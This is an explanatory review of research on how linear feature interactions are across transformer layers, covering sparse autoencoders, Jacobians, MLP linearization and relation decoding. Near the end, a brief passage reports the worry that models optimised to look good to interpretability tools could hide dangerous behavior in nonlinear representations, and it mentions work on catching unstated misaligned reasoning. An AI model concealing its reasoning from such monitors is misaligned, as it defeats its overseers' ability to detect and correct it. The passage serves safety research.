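# How Linear Are the Interactions Between Features Across Transformer Layers?

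## What it means for one feature to act linearly on another

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to produce a probability for every possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the layers produce this output. Researchers describe the process as features in one layer acting on features in later layers. A feature is a direction or learned unit inside the model that is active when the text has some property, such as mentioning Texas.

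Many of their methods treat that action as linear. Loosely, this means that doubling the cause doubles the effect, and that two causes together produce the sum of their separate effects. Strictly, a linear map multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, and an affine map also adds a constant vector, but most researchers in this field call both "linear". No transformer is affine from end to end. How close its individual steps come to being affine is an empirical question, and researchers have measured quite different things under the name "linearity".

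### The parts of a transformer, and where they stop being linear

Most later work uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer reads the stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another. Multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of any later layer therefore gives a table of direct connections between the two, whose entries are called virtual weights. Apart from normalization, this direct route is linear by design.

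A layer adds to the stream twice, first through attention and then through an MLP. Attention moves information between token positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one attention head at position i as the sum, over all positions j up to i, of

a_ij · x_j W_OV

Here x_j is the vector at position j, and W_OV is a fixed matrix, called the OV circuit, that determines what the head copies. The number a_ij is the weight that position i puts on position j, and these weights together form the attention pattern. The head would be linear if the weights were constant, but the model recomputes them for every text. It multiplies the vector at position i, a fixed matrix W_QK (the QK circuit) and the vector at position j to get a score. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential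 by their total, so that the weights sum to 1.

Attention has two nonlinearities. The first is in the score, which is a dot product of two vectors and so pairs each feature at position i with each feature at position j. Each pair contributes the product of the two features' strengths and a fixed coefficient, so doubling both strengths quadruples the contribution. Removing either feature reduces that pair's contribution to zero, though the remaining feature can still contribute through its other pairs. The second nonlinearity is the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights. With only two positions and equal scores, each position gets a weight of 0.5. Adding 1 to one of the scores raises its weight to 0.73, and adding another 1 raises it only to 0.88.

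The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by an input matrix, applies an activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix. The activation function's outputs are the neurons, and a typical MLP has four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. The simplest activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. GELU, common in older language models, is a similar but smooth function. Elhage and colleagues could extend their linear analysis through attention layers by saving the attention patterns and treating them as fixed, but they could not extend it through the MLP because of the GELU. Many newer models use a gated MLP, which also multiplies two projections of the same input together.

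Modern models normalize the stream before each read. The standard version, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division is the only step that isn't affine, because the denominator depends on the vector itself. A variant, RMSNorm, skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square. For example, the vector (1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so RMSNorm leaves it unchanged. If the first number rises to 7, the root mean square becomes 5 and the output becomes (1.4, 0.2). The second output falls from 1 to 0.2 even though the second input hasn't changed.

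The activation function, the query-key product, the softmax and the normalization denominator have different mathematical forms, so a measurement of one does not apply to the others. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), for example, gives an explicit formula for how features interact inside an MLP, but lists attention and layer normalization as nonlinearities that still need their own formulas.

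### Features, sparse autoencoders and probes

Researchers moved away from neurons, the obvious unit of description, because single neurons seemed to respond to several kinds of feature at once, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them.

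A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the smearing. It is a small network with two steps. In the notation of Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, an encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations,

s = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and a decoder rebuilds the vector as W_dec s + b_dec. The function φ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The training objective penalizes both the rebuilding error and the total activation of the features, so each vector ends up as a sum of a few columns of W_dec, and each column is one feature's direction. The rebuilding step is affine. The step that settles which features are on is not.

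In November 2026, two groups argued for returning to neurons as the unit of analysis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, call neurons sparse, describable and predictable. One can ask whether interactions are linear between features or between neurons, but the answers may differ because the choice of unit changes what counts as an interaction.

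To train a linear probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, such as whether a statement is true, collects activations from texts with and without it, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a review of circuit research by several organizations, classify probes as the supervised way to study what a model represents and SAEs as the unsupervised way. They add that neither method shows how the model computes with those representations.

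Linear interactions between features are easy to confuse with linear representations. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah defines linear representations by two properties: features combine by addition, and a feature's intensity corresponds to the scaling of its vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats whether a linear function can recover a feature's value as a separate question. All of this concerns how a single layer represents information. A model can represent two features as perpendicular directions and still have them interact nonlinearly, for example by feeding both into a neuron that fires only when both are present.

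### Four claims under one word

Take such a neuron. Let a and b be the strengths of two features, and let the neuron's output be

f(a, b) = ReLU(a + b − 1)

This is about the smallest case in which the different senses of "linear" come apart.

One sense is average fit, meaning that a single affine map comes close to the true outputs over a body of data. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) measures MLPs this way. It fits Wx + b to the block's output by least squares and reports the share of the output's variance that this affine map explains on held-out data. For the small neuron, if features a and b are each either off (0) or on (1) and all four combinations are equally common, the best affine fit is 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25.

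| a | b | Output | Best affine fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The squared errors add up to 0.25, and the squared deviations of the output from its mean add up to 0.75, so the affine map explains two thirds of the variance. This share depends on the data as well as the neuron. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the explained share is 2p/(1 + p), which for the same neuron is 95% when p is 0.9 and 18% when p is 0.1. A good average fit supports the claim that a matrix could replace the layer on similar text with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show what a particular feature does on a particular prompt, especially if the feature is rare and so adds little to the variance.

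In another sense, one feature acts linearly on another if the response is a straight line. The researcher holds the context fixed, changes the strength of one feature, and measures one later feature or output. The natural tool is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each output for a very small change in each input. Farnik and colleagues compute it between SAE features on the input side of an MLP and SAE features on its output side. They are explicit that it is a local measure, so an entry near zero means only that a small change has almost no effect. Such an entry can be badly misleading, as the neuron shows. At a = 0.5 and b = 0, the sum inside the ReLU is −0.5, so the output and its derivative with respect to a are both 0, yet raising a to 2 raises the output to 1. With b = 1, the response to a is a straight line of slope 1 from a = 0 upwards, and the derivative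 at any point above 0 predicts the whole line. Whether a acts linearly on the output therefore depends on the context. Where it does, the researcher can predict the effect of scaling or removing that one feature, in that context and over the range tested.

Researchers can also make an interaction linear by holding parts of the model fixed. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this to draw attribution graphs, which map the contributions of active features to one another on a single prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values on that prompt, and they replace the MLPs with transcoders, sparse networks that imitate an MLP's output. This makes the pre-activation of each later feature, the number that goes into its threshold, linear in the activations of earlier features. If the example's output stands for such a feature,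 its pre-activation is a + b − 1. At a = b = 1, the contributions are 1 from a, 1 from b and −1 from the constant. They sum exactly to the pre-activation because of how the researchers set the problem up, so the exact sum is not evidence that the original model behaves linearly. The contributions describe the computation on the unchanged prompt. If someone changes a feature, the threshold may take effect, and the frozen parts might also have changed if they had been free to. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away, and they check their graphs by perturbing the original model.

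The remaining sense is additivity, meaning that the joint effect of several features equals the sum of their separate effects. Start the neuron at a = b = 1, where the output is 1. Removing either a or b lowers the output by 1. Removing both also lowers it by 1, whereas the separate effects add up to 2. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how far a model departs from additivity. They keep or remove subsets of the SAE features active on a prompt, record some aspect of the model's behavior for each subset, and fit the best sum of individual effects. The share of variance that this fit leaves unexplained is the additivity residual. For the small neuron, with all four subsets equally likely, the residual is one third, the same share that the affine fit in the table left unexplained. Any explanation built from a set of features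 relies on predicting what happens when several of them are removed or boosted together, and a residual near zero supports such predictions.

These four properties mostly do not imply one another. All four hold if the computation is affine over every state that matters, and Ma and colleagues prove that their residual must then be zero. The function a² + b² is additive, since each feature's effect is the same whatever the other does, but neither response is a straight line. For the product ab, the response to a is a straight line with slope b for any fixed b, but the effects do not add. Starting from a = b = 1, removing either feature lowers the product by 1, and so does removing both. The query-key score and the gated MLP contain products of this kind, so straight-line responses found one feature at a time are weak evidence about features in combination.

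### Reading weights or testing cases

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the goal of reading a neural network the way one reads a computer program. Linear interactions between features would serve that goal. A weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where both appear. If features acted on each other only through such weights, a researcher could read each interaction from the weights once and add up the contributions, without running the model on many inputs.

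Even if features act linearly on one another, a large virtual weight can join two features that never interact on real text. Features outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so their directions overlap. This overlap produces what Turner and colleagues call interference weights, which are connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. The useful weights still have to be separated from the useless ones, but the weights at least stay the same from prompt to prompt.

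The shortcut doesn't work when interactions are nonlinear. As the small neuron shows, we can't learn what feature a does with b switched on by testing it with b switched off, and the number of combinations doubles with every feature added. Sixteen features have 65,536 on/off combinations on a single prompt. Ma and colleagues, who work with sixteen at a time, sample 384 of them. Intermediate strengths add more cases, and so does each new prompt. Sharkey and colleagues' standard for understanding a network is being able to use its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, which is hard to meet by testing case by case.

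Linear approximations are nonetheless used in practice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-standing focus on decomposing models completely toward nearer-term safety work, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not state. One of the team's tools is the Jacobian lens, which averages Jacobians over many token positions to read out the concepts present at a given layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that gradients from some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version clusters the activations at each layer, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. The improved lens is still a single matrix per layer, but it surfaces the intermediate steps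 of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

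## How well one matrix can stand in for a layer

Consecutive layers of a language model can look almost perfectly linear. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, tested decoder models, the kind that generate text, from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. They collected the vectors entering a layer for many tokens as the rows of a matrix X, and the vectors leaving it as the rows of Y. They subtracted the mean from each and scaled each so that its squared entries summed to 1. The linearity score is then

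1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

where A can be any square matrix of the right size. This generalizes an older measure, Procrustes similarity, which allows only rotations and reflections. Because the squared entries of Y sum to 1, the score equals the share of variance that the best matrix explains, which makes it a measure of average fit. Layers in all the models scored close to 1, and the headline figure was 0.99.

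### What the residual connection contributes

A layer adds an update to the residual stream, so its output is y = x + u, where x is the input and u is the update. Suppose u is one tenth as long as x and can't be predicted from it. If we copy the input as our prediction of y, the squared error is 0.01 times the squared length of x. The squared length of y averages 1.01 times that of x, because x and u are uncorrelated. Copying therefore leaves 0.01/1.01 of the variance unexplained, just under 1%, so the layer scores 0.99 even though its update is pure noise in this example.

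Copying the input explains 1/(1 + r²) of the variance, where r is the length of the update relative to the input. This is 92% for r = 0.3 and 80% for r = 0.5. At r = 0.1, a perfectly linear layer scores 1 and a perfectly unpredictable one scores 0.99, so a layer's linearity can change its score by only 0.01.

Razzhigaev and colleagues report that each layer's update has a small norm compared with the residual stream, and that linearity drops significantly when they subtract the layer's input and measure only the update. They also found a long tail of errors in some layers of OPT-1.3B, where one matrix approximates the layer well for most tokens but very badly for a few.

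Their pruning experiments have a similar weakness as evidence. They deleted the most linear layers one after another and found that a model could lose a few with little harm. Replacing the layers with linear maps trained to imitate the originals raised the model's error less than deleting them did. But deleting a layer amounts to replacing it with a copy of its input. If the model still works well after that, the layer's update was dispensable, which is little evidence that the update was linear.

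In another experiment, small models were trained with a penalty that pulled the vectors of neighboring layers into alignment. The linearity scores fell, though one might expect the penalty to raise them. A 650-million-parameter model's average score on a set of language benchmarks rose from 43.3 to 46.1.

Other work uses "linear" to describe the path a token takes through the network. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, compute a line-shape score, which equals 1 if all the updates to a token point in the same direction. They find that paths become straighter during training. A path can be straight however nonlinear the function that produces the updates is, so this finding is not evidence for or against the possibility of replacing a layer with a matrix.

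### Fitting the MLP by itself

A fairer test leaves out the residual connection. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, had already run one on BERT, an older model that encodes text rather than generating it. They wrote each of BERT's output vectors as a sum of four terms: the input embedding, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the accumulated constants. With attention weights and normalization factors treated as fixed, only the MLP term was nonlinear. The MLPs' activation functions are close to linear for large inputs, so the MLPs might still have been nearly linear in practice if training had kept their inputs in that range. To test this, they fitted a linear regression to every MLP, using almost 900,000 tokens of European Parliament proceedings. The regressions left between 30% and 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

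More recent studies fit a matrix to each MLP separately, then put it in place of the MLP in the running model to see how the model is affected. Whipp did this for all twelve MLPs in each of three small models, GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. The share of variance explained ranged from 0.22 to 0.996, with no steady trend across depth. Both extremes are in GPT-2, where the share is 0.996 at layer 2 (counting from 0), 0.22 at layer 8 and about 0.7 in the last two layers. Pythia-160m has the same size and activation function as GPT-2, but the share at layer 1 is 0.45 in Pythia-160m and 0.95 in GPT-2.

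Even without the residual connection, the score can overstate how linear a layer is, because the output dimensions that vary most dominate the variance. In GPT-2, one dimension has about 100 times the variance of the median one. Layer 2 scores 0.996 but is linear mainly in a single direction, and the same fit explains only 16% of the variance in the median output dimension. Pythia's layer 0 has a lower overall score, 0.92, but the fit explains 89% of the variance in its median dimension, so the layer is linear across many more of its output dimensions.

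Bad fitting can cause the opposite error. When Whipp trained a linear layer by gradient descent for 3,000 steps on GPT-2's layer 1, it explained about 25% of the variance, against 95% for the exact least-squares solution. A careless experimenter would have declared this MLP highly nonlinear. (The studies that solve for the matrix directly avoid this trap.)

Simple products of two inputs don't account for what the best matrix misses either. Whipp added sixteen learned product terms to each fit, and the explained share typically rose by less than 0.01. The largest gain in any of the 36 MLPs was 0.13. This held even for llama-160m, which has gated MLPs.

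A matrix that fits a layer well can still damage the model more than one that fits poorly, because later layers can be very sensitive to a small error and barely affected by a large one. Researchers usually measure the damage by perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric average probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. Replacing llama-160m's layer 0 with a matrix raised perplexity by 76 points from about 41, despite a fit of 0.96. Replacing GPT-2's layer 0, with a worse fit of 0.79, raised it by only 2.6 points from about 64. In two MLPs of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, the best matrix explained only 4% to 7% of the variance, yet swapping it in raised perplexity by just 3 to 5 points from about 20.

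### Replacing MLPs in larger models

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, used perplexity as the main measure and tested models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Each MLP's substitute is a matrix plus a constant vector, fitted by ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large weights) to 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows the increase in perplexity when only one MLP is replaced.

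| Model | Parameters | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345M | 23 of 24 | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | all 36 | layer 5, +0.38% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162M | 5 of 12 | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 405M | 6 of 24 | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | 6 of 16 | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% |
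| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | all 32 | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513% |

An increase of 1.9% is barely noticeable, while an increase of 513% means that the average probability of the correct token falls to about a sixth of what it was, which makes the model practically useless. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase is under 4% for each of the middle layers, 7 to 15, and the layers with large increases are at the two ends. None of the layers tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B has an increase this small, although Balogh writes that every model has middle layers that do.

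GPT-2 is clearly easier to linearize than Pythia. Balogh points to the architecture: in GPT-2 the MLP works on the output of attention, whereas in Pythia both read the same input in parallel, which may leave the MLP more to compute. Whipp compares GPT-2 with Pythia-160m and concludes that linearity is learned, not architectural. Both models use the same activation function, so it can't explain the difference, but other parts of the architecture still could, because the models differ in the parallel layout and in how they encode position. Neither Balogh nor Whipp trained two models that differ in only one of these respects.

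#### A gate that chooses between the matrix and the MLP

A layer might need its nonlinearity for only some tokens. To test this, Balogh computed the loss on each token twice, once with the full MLP and once with the matrix, and trained a classifier to predict from the MLP's input whether the matrix would be good enough. The simplest classifier is a logistic regression, which splits the activation space with one hyperplane. Inputs on one side go to the matrix and the rest go to the MLP. This takes only one parameter per dimension plus a bias, and larger classifiers brought no consistent benefit.

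In the GPT-2 models, the gates sent 25% to 56% of tokens through the matrix while raising perplexity by less than 1%. At 4 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium and 11 of 36 in GPT-2 Large, the gated model had slightly lower perplexity than the original. These gains are tiny, and chance may account for some of them. The largest in GPT-2 Medium is 0.10%, measured on 12,000 tokens after picking the best of four gates at each layer. The share of tokens sent through the matrix also doesn't measure how much of the computation is linear. The training labels normally mark half of all tokens as safe for the matrix, choosing those for which using it does the least harm, so a gate that routes about half of them is partly reproducing its labels.

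The gates classify individual tokens only slightly better than guessing, scoring between 0.54 and 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They still work because most of their mistakes do almost no harm.

A token's identity is a poor predictor of how much it needs the MLP. Balogh first thought that the gates had learned to separate function words such as "the" from content words, and the data did show that correlation. But thirteen properties of a token, including its frequency and part of speech, together explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how much it needed the MLP. A list of 221 tokens that seemed to need the MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles was nearly useless on another set. Of the 149 that appeared again, only 47 still needed the MLP, and for 40 the matrix did better than the MLP. The correlation between tokens' scores on the two sets was 0.04, and on fiction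 it was slightly negative.

So the same word needs nonlinear processing in one sentence and not in the next. Balogh argues that the need depends on context, because a gate given only what earlier layers have added to the token does about as well as one given everything (0.605 against 0.609 at layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium). However, a gate based on broad token type scores 0.607 at the same layer, so this comparison alone is weak evidence for context. The failure of the word lists on new text is much stronger evidence. Sorting the activations into 20 clusters also failed to separate the two cases, as no cluster was reliably linear or reliably nonlinear.

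#### Does the model improve without the nonlinearity?

Balogh's boldest claim is that some MLPs in the middle of GPT-2 Medium were "actively harmful". As evidence, Balogh replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 with fixed matrices and fine-tuned the rest of the model on Wikipedia text. Perplexity first rose by 17.9%, then fell to 10.2% below the original after 2,000 training steps.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia would improve any model's score on Wikipedia, so the result means little without a control. Balogh ran one:

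| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Four MLPs replaced, longer fine-tuning | −13.5% |
| No replacement, plain fine-tuning | −14.8% |
| Four MLPs blended with matrices by trained gates | −17.3% |

The fully linear version did worse than the control, which was plain fine-tuning. Only the version that kept its MLPs and mixed their output with that of the matrices did better than the control. The matrices had about 64% of the weight in that mix. This is decent evidence that the four layers have more nonlinear capacity than they need. It doesn't show that the MLPs were harmful, because removing them made the model worse than the control, and the version that did better also had matrices and gates that the control lacked.

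Whipp ran a similar control on single MLPs in GPT-2 and got a similar result. Several of the fine-tuned substitutes beat the unmodified model, but none beat the original MLP after the same amount of fine-tuning.

### What a low average cost hides

Perplexity averages over all tokens, but linearizing a layer affects some tokens far more than others. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh found that using the matrix increased the loss by a median of only 0.003, but by 0.45 at the 95th percentile. For one token in twenty, then, the probability of the correct token falls by more than a third. This may be acceptable to someone who wants a model that takes less compute, but the average is close to irrelevant to someone who wants to know how the model handles a rare kind of request. The cases that interest them could all lie in the tail, and there is no simple way to identify those cases from the word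 or the region of activation space.

Error also grows when several layers are replaced at once. Replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 in GPT-2 Medium raises the error by at most about 2.5%. If these increases compounded, four replacements would raise it by at most 10% and twelve by at most about 34%. The measured increases, before any fine-tuning, were 17.9% for four and 246% for twelve, though the comparison is rough because the single-layer tests used different stretches of text. A likely reason for the larger increases is that each matrix was fitted to inputs from the intact model. Once layer 10 has been replaced, layer 11 receives vectors unlike those its matrix was fitted to, and the mismatch gets worse with each further replacement.

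Balogh replaced layers one at a time, from the middle outward, and fine-tuned the model for 50 steps after each replacement. Perplexity returned exactly to its original value with five layers replaced, but was 72% higher with twelve. The experiment had no control for the fine-tuning, so the five-layer result can't be attributed to the replacements alone.

A matrix fitted to one kind of text may also fail on another. Before any fine-tuning, replacing four layers raised perplexity by 17.9% on Wikipedia but 36.7% on passages from novels. After fine-tuning, the increase on the novels was 38.6%. Balogh attributes this increase to the fine-tuning on Wikipedia, but nearly all of it was there beforehand. Whipp found that each model's pattern of linear and nonlinear layers was much the same for encyclopedia articles, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles. But that study fitted new matrices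 to each text, so a layer could be about equally easy to linearize on all three and still need a different matrix for each.

### One matrix for one kind of fact

If we allow a different matrix for every input, linearity is almost guaranteed. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reproduces a model's output for a given input nearly exactly with a linear map. It holds the activation function's nonlinear term, the attention weights and the normalization at their values for that input, so the map is again linear by construction. A more interesting intermediate case uses a single matrix for a whole family of sentences.

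Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied sentences such as "Miles Davis plays the", which the model should complete with "trumpet". The subject is Miles Davis, the object is the trumpet, and the relation is playing an instrument. They took the vector s at the last token of the subject, partway through the model, and asked whether an affine map could turn it into the final vector from which the model predicts the object. Such a map has to approximate the combined effect of many layers, including their attention.

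They got the map from the model's own derivatives. For one subject with vector s₀, let F(s₀) be the final vector and J the Jacobian of F at s₀. For another subject, a first-order approximation gives

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

The researchers computed this for eight example subjects and averaged the results to get one matrix W and one constant vector b for the relation. The Jacobian lens, the readout tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses the same kind of averaging, but over many different texts and without the constant.

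The averaged map's output changed in roughly the right direction but by too little, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied W by a factor β, about 2.25 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They attribute the shortfall to normalization, which hides changes in a vector's length. Whatever the cause, the correction is a sign of nonlinearity, because if the response were a straight line, its slope would be the same everywhere and β would be 1.

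They tested each map in two ways. A map is faithful if its top prediction matches the model's. It passes the causal test if inverting it gives a change to the subject vector that makes the model name a different object, such as a guitar for Miles Davis. They tried 47 relations, using only facts the model got right. In 48% of the relations, the map was faithful for most subjects. For companies and their CEOs, no linear method they tried was faithful for more than 6% of subjects, though GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies.

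Where the map works, it describes a late stage of the computation. It did much worse when applied to the subject's starting vector, before any processing by the early layers. The early layers evidently assemble facts about the subject, and the linear part extracts one of them.

#### What later work found

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that the linear description tends to fail for rare facts. Across 25 factual relations, success on the causal test correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training data. Nearly perfect maps formed once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B and 2,000 times for GPT-J, no matter how early in training that happened.

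The maps are also less specific to their relations than they look. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps worked on relations they weren't made for, a few with more than 70% accuracy. For example, a map from a capital city to its country does much the same as one from a dish to its country. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties such as "country of X". They also compressed all 47 maps from about 788 million numbers to fewer than a million, and still got more accurate answers than the original Jacobian method.

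Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the original experiment on OLMo-3-7B. The map for capital cities agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and the map for people's fathers 7.5%. To see how much of this spread comes from the relation itself, they built a readout that doesn't use the relation. It averages Jacobians for the neutral prompt "… is known for" and ranks the words associated with a subject. Across 28 relations, the maps tended to be more faithful when this readout ranked the model's answers higher, with a correlation of 0.74. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. They interpret this to mean that a relation looks linear when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector, which is more often true of a country's capital than of a person's father.

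A swapping experiment supports this. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and for which the model correctly named both cities. The capital map got only 12 of the 22 capitals right. When they replaced its matrix with the one from the largest-city map and kept its constant vector, the resulting map still got 12 capitals right. The constant vector alone got none. So the matrix brings out what the model associates with the country, the constant steers toward one kind of answer, and neither seems to be a "capital of" function by itself.

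The scoring is also generous in places. All these tests compare only the first token of the answer. For the relation between people and their universities, the model's first token is "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can look faithful without encoding anything about the individual people. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and the scaling factor on the same subjects they scored, which somewhat inflates their percentages.

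*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), however, trained its maps on many more examples per relation and found linear structure where the eight-example Jacobians had shown a lack of it. Averaged over its models, the maps did best on facts about people and worst on facts about films. A trained map, like a linear probe, can show that the answer can be recovered from the subject's vector without showing that the model recovers it that way. The Jacobian method is stricter on this point because it uses the model's own response. According to Rohweder and colleagues, *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that the linearity of a relation also changes with the model, the layer and even the wording of the question.

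### The "secretly almost linear" thesis

Beren Millidge's post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (2023) presents the broadest version of this idea, arguing that the representations inside neural networks are almost completely linear. It supports this with a long list of methods that work better than expected. For example, people can average the weights of two models and get a working model, read properties off activations with linear probes, and remove a concept by erasing a few directions. Millidge calls the evidence circumstantial and the post speculative.

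After commenters pressed him, Millidge narrowed the claim to the features inside the network, which can supposedly be added and scaled like vectors. He called the map from input to output "clearly nonlinear". He guessed that networks are about 90% linear in their feature representations, but warned that the number was completely uncalibrated.

The layer replacements can't refute this narrower claim, because a network can store features linearly and still compute with them nonlinearly. The relation maps are more direct evidence, and they suggest that the claim holds well for common, prominent facts and badly for rare ones. A single figure such as 90% would hide that difference.

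The post also suggests that if representations are mostly linear, little besides superposition stands in the way of a complete mechanistic understanding. That conclusion also requires the computation between features to be simple, and the measurements are evidence against this. A single matrix explains as little as 22% of what an MLP does in GPT-2, and replacing the first MLP of Pythia-2.8B with a single matrix breaks the model.

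One reason Millidge gives for near-linearity is that networks use almost-linear activation functions such as ReLU and GELU. Balogh makes a similar argument. But these functions are close to linear only on either side of zero, so a neuron behaves linearly only if its input stays on one side. Whether it does depends on training. Mickus and colleagues tested this possibility in BERT, and the linear fit fell well short.

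Millidge also suggests that the thesis could be wrong without anyone noticing, because people may find linear structure only because it is the only kind they can see. Millidge adds that if developers trained models to look good to interpretability tools, dangerous behavior might move into nonlinear representations that the tools miss. Average scores would not reliably reveal this, since a matrix can score well on average even when one token in twenty depends heavily on the part of the layer it leaves out.

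One commenter thought that testing whether a network f is linear would take less effort than debating it. The test compares f(kx) with k·f(x), and f(x + y) with f(x) + f(y), and measures the differences. The regressions above come close to doing this for whole layers, but they cannot show which features are responsible for the misfit. That requires varying a single feature and measuring how another responds after the MLP.

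## From one feature to another through an MLP

Farnik and colleagues ran this kind of test on Pythia models, a family of small open language models whose MLPs have an input matrix, a GELU and an output matrix. They trained one SAE on the vectors entering an MLP and another on the vectors leaving it. Both SAEs use TopK, which keeps only the 32 largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. The first SAE's decoder rebuilds the input vector from its active features, the MLP transforms that vector, and the second SAE's encoder computes the output features from the result.

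### What the derivative depends on

Applying the chain rule to these steps gives the Jacobian between the active features:

J = (E W₂) D (W₁ F)

The columns of F are the decoder directions of the active input features, and the rows of E are the encoder directions of the active output features. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's two matrices. D is a diagonal matrix containing the GELU's slope at each neuron. For a given set of active features, only D varies from token to token. D accounts for all of the MLP's nonlinearity, so if changing one input feature barely changes the slopes, the output features respond almost linearly.

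With ordinary SAEs, each output feature typically depends a little on many input features. To make each one depend on only a few, Farnik and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs, whose training objective also penalizes the average absolute size of the entries of J. The penalty is practical to compute because at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries can be nonzero for any token, out of about a billion for a pair of SAEs with 32,000 features each. At a suitable strength, it makes large entries far rarer, and the SAEs still reconstruct the activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs do. The same training on models with randomized weights gave much denser Jacobians, so some of the sparsity reflects structure that the real models learned.

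### Response curves one pair at a time

A derivative describes only small changes, so to test larger ones, Farnik and colleagues held the other input features at their values on a real token, varied one feature across its range, and recorded one output feature. In a sample of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% were shaped like a JumpReLU, which stays at zero up to a threshold and then jumps onto a straight line, and 2% had neither shape. They give these percentages alongside plots for layer 3 of Pythia-70m, and report that the vast majority of curves are also linear at layer 15 of Pythia-410m.

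At that layer of Pythia-410m, they also subtracted a fixed 1 from the input feature's activation, a fairly large change given that the median activation of an active input feature was 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the Jacobian entry nearly exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature. Most of the failures belong to a cluster, which they estimated at about 2.5% of pairs, where the derivative was near zero but the change was large. For these pairs, the curve usually had a jump, and the input feature's activation was just above it. The curve is nearly flat at that point, but subtracting 1 moves the input past the jump, and the output drops to zero.

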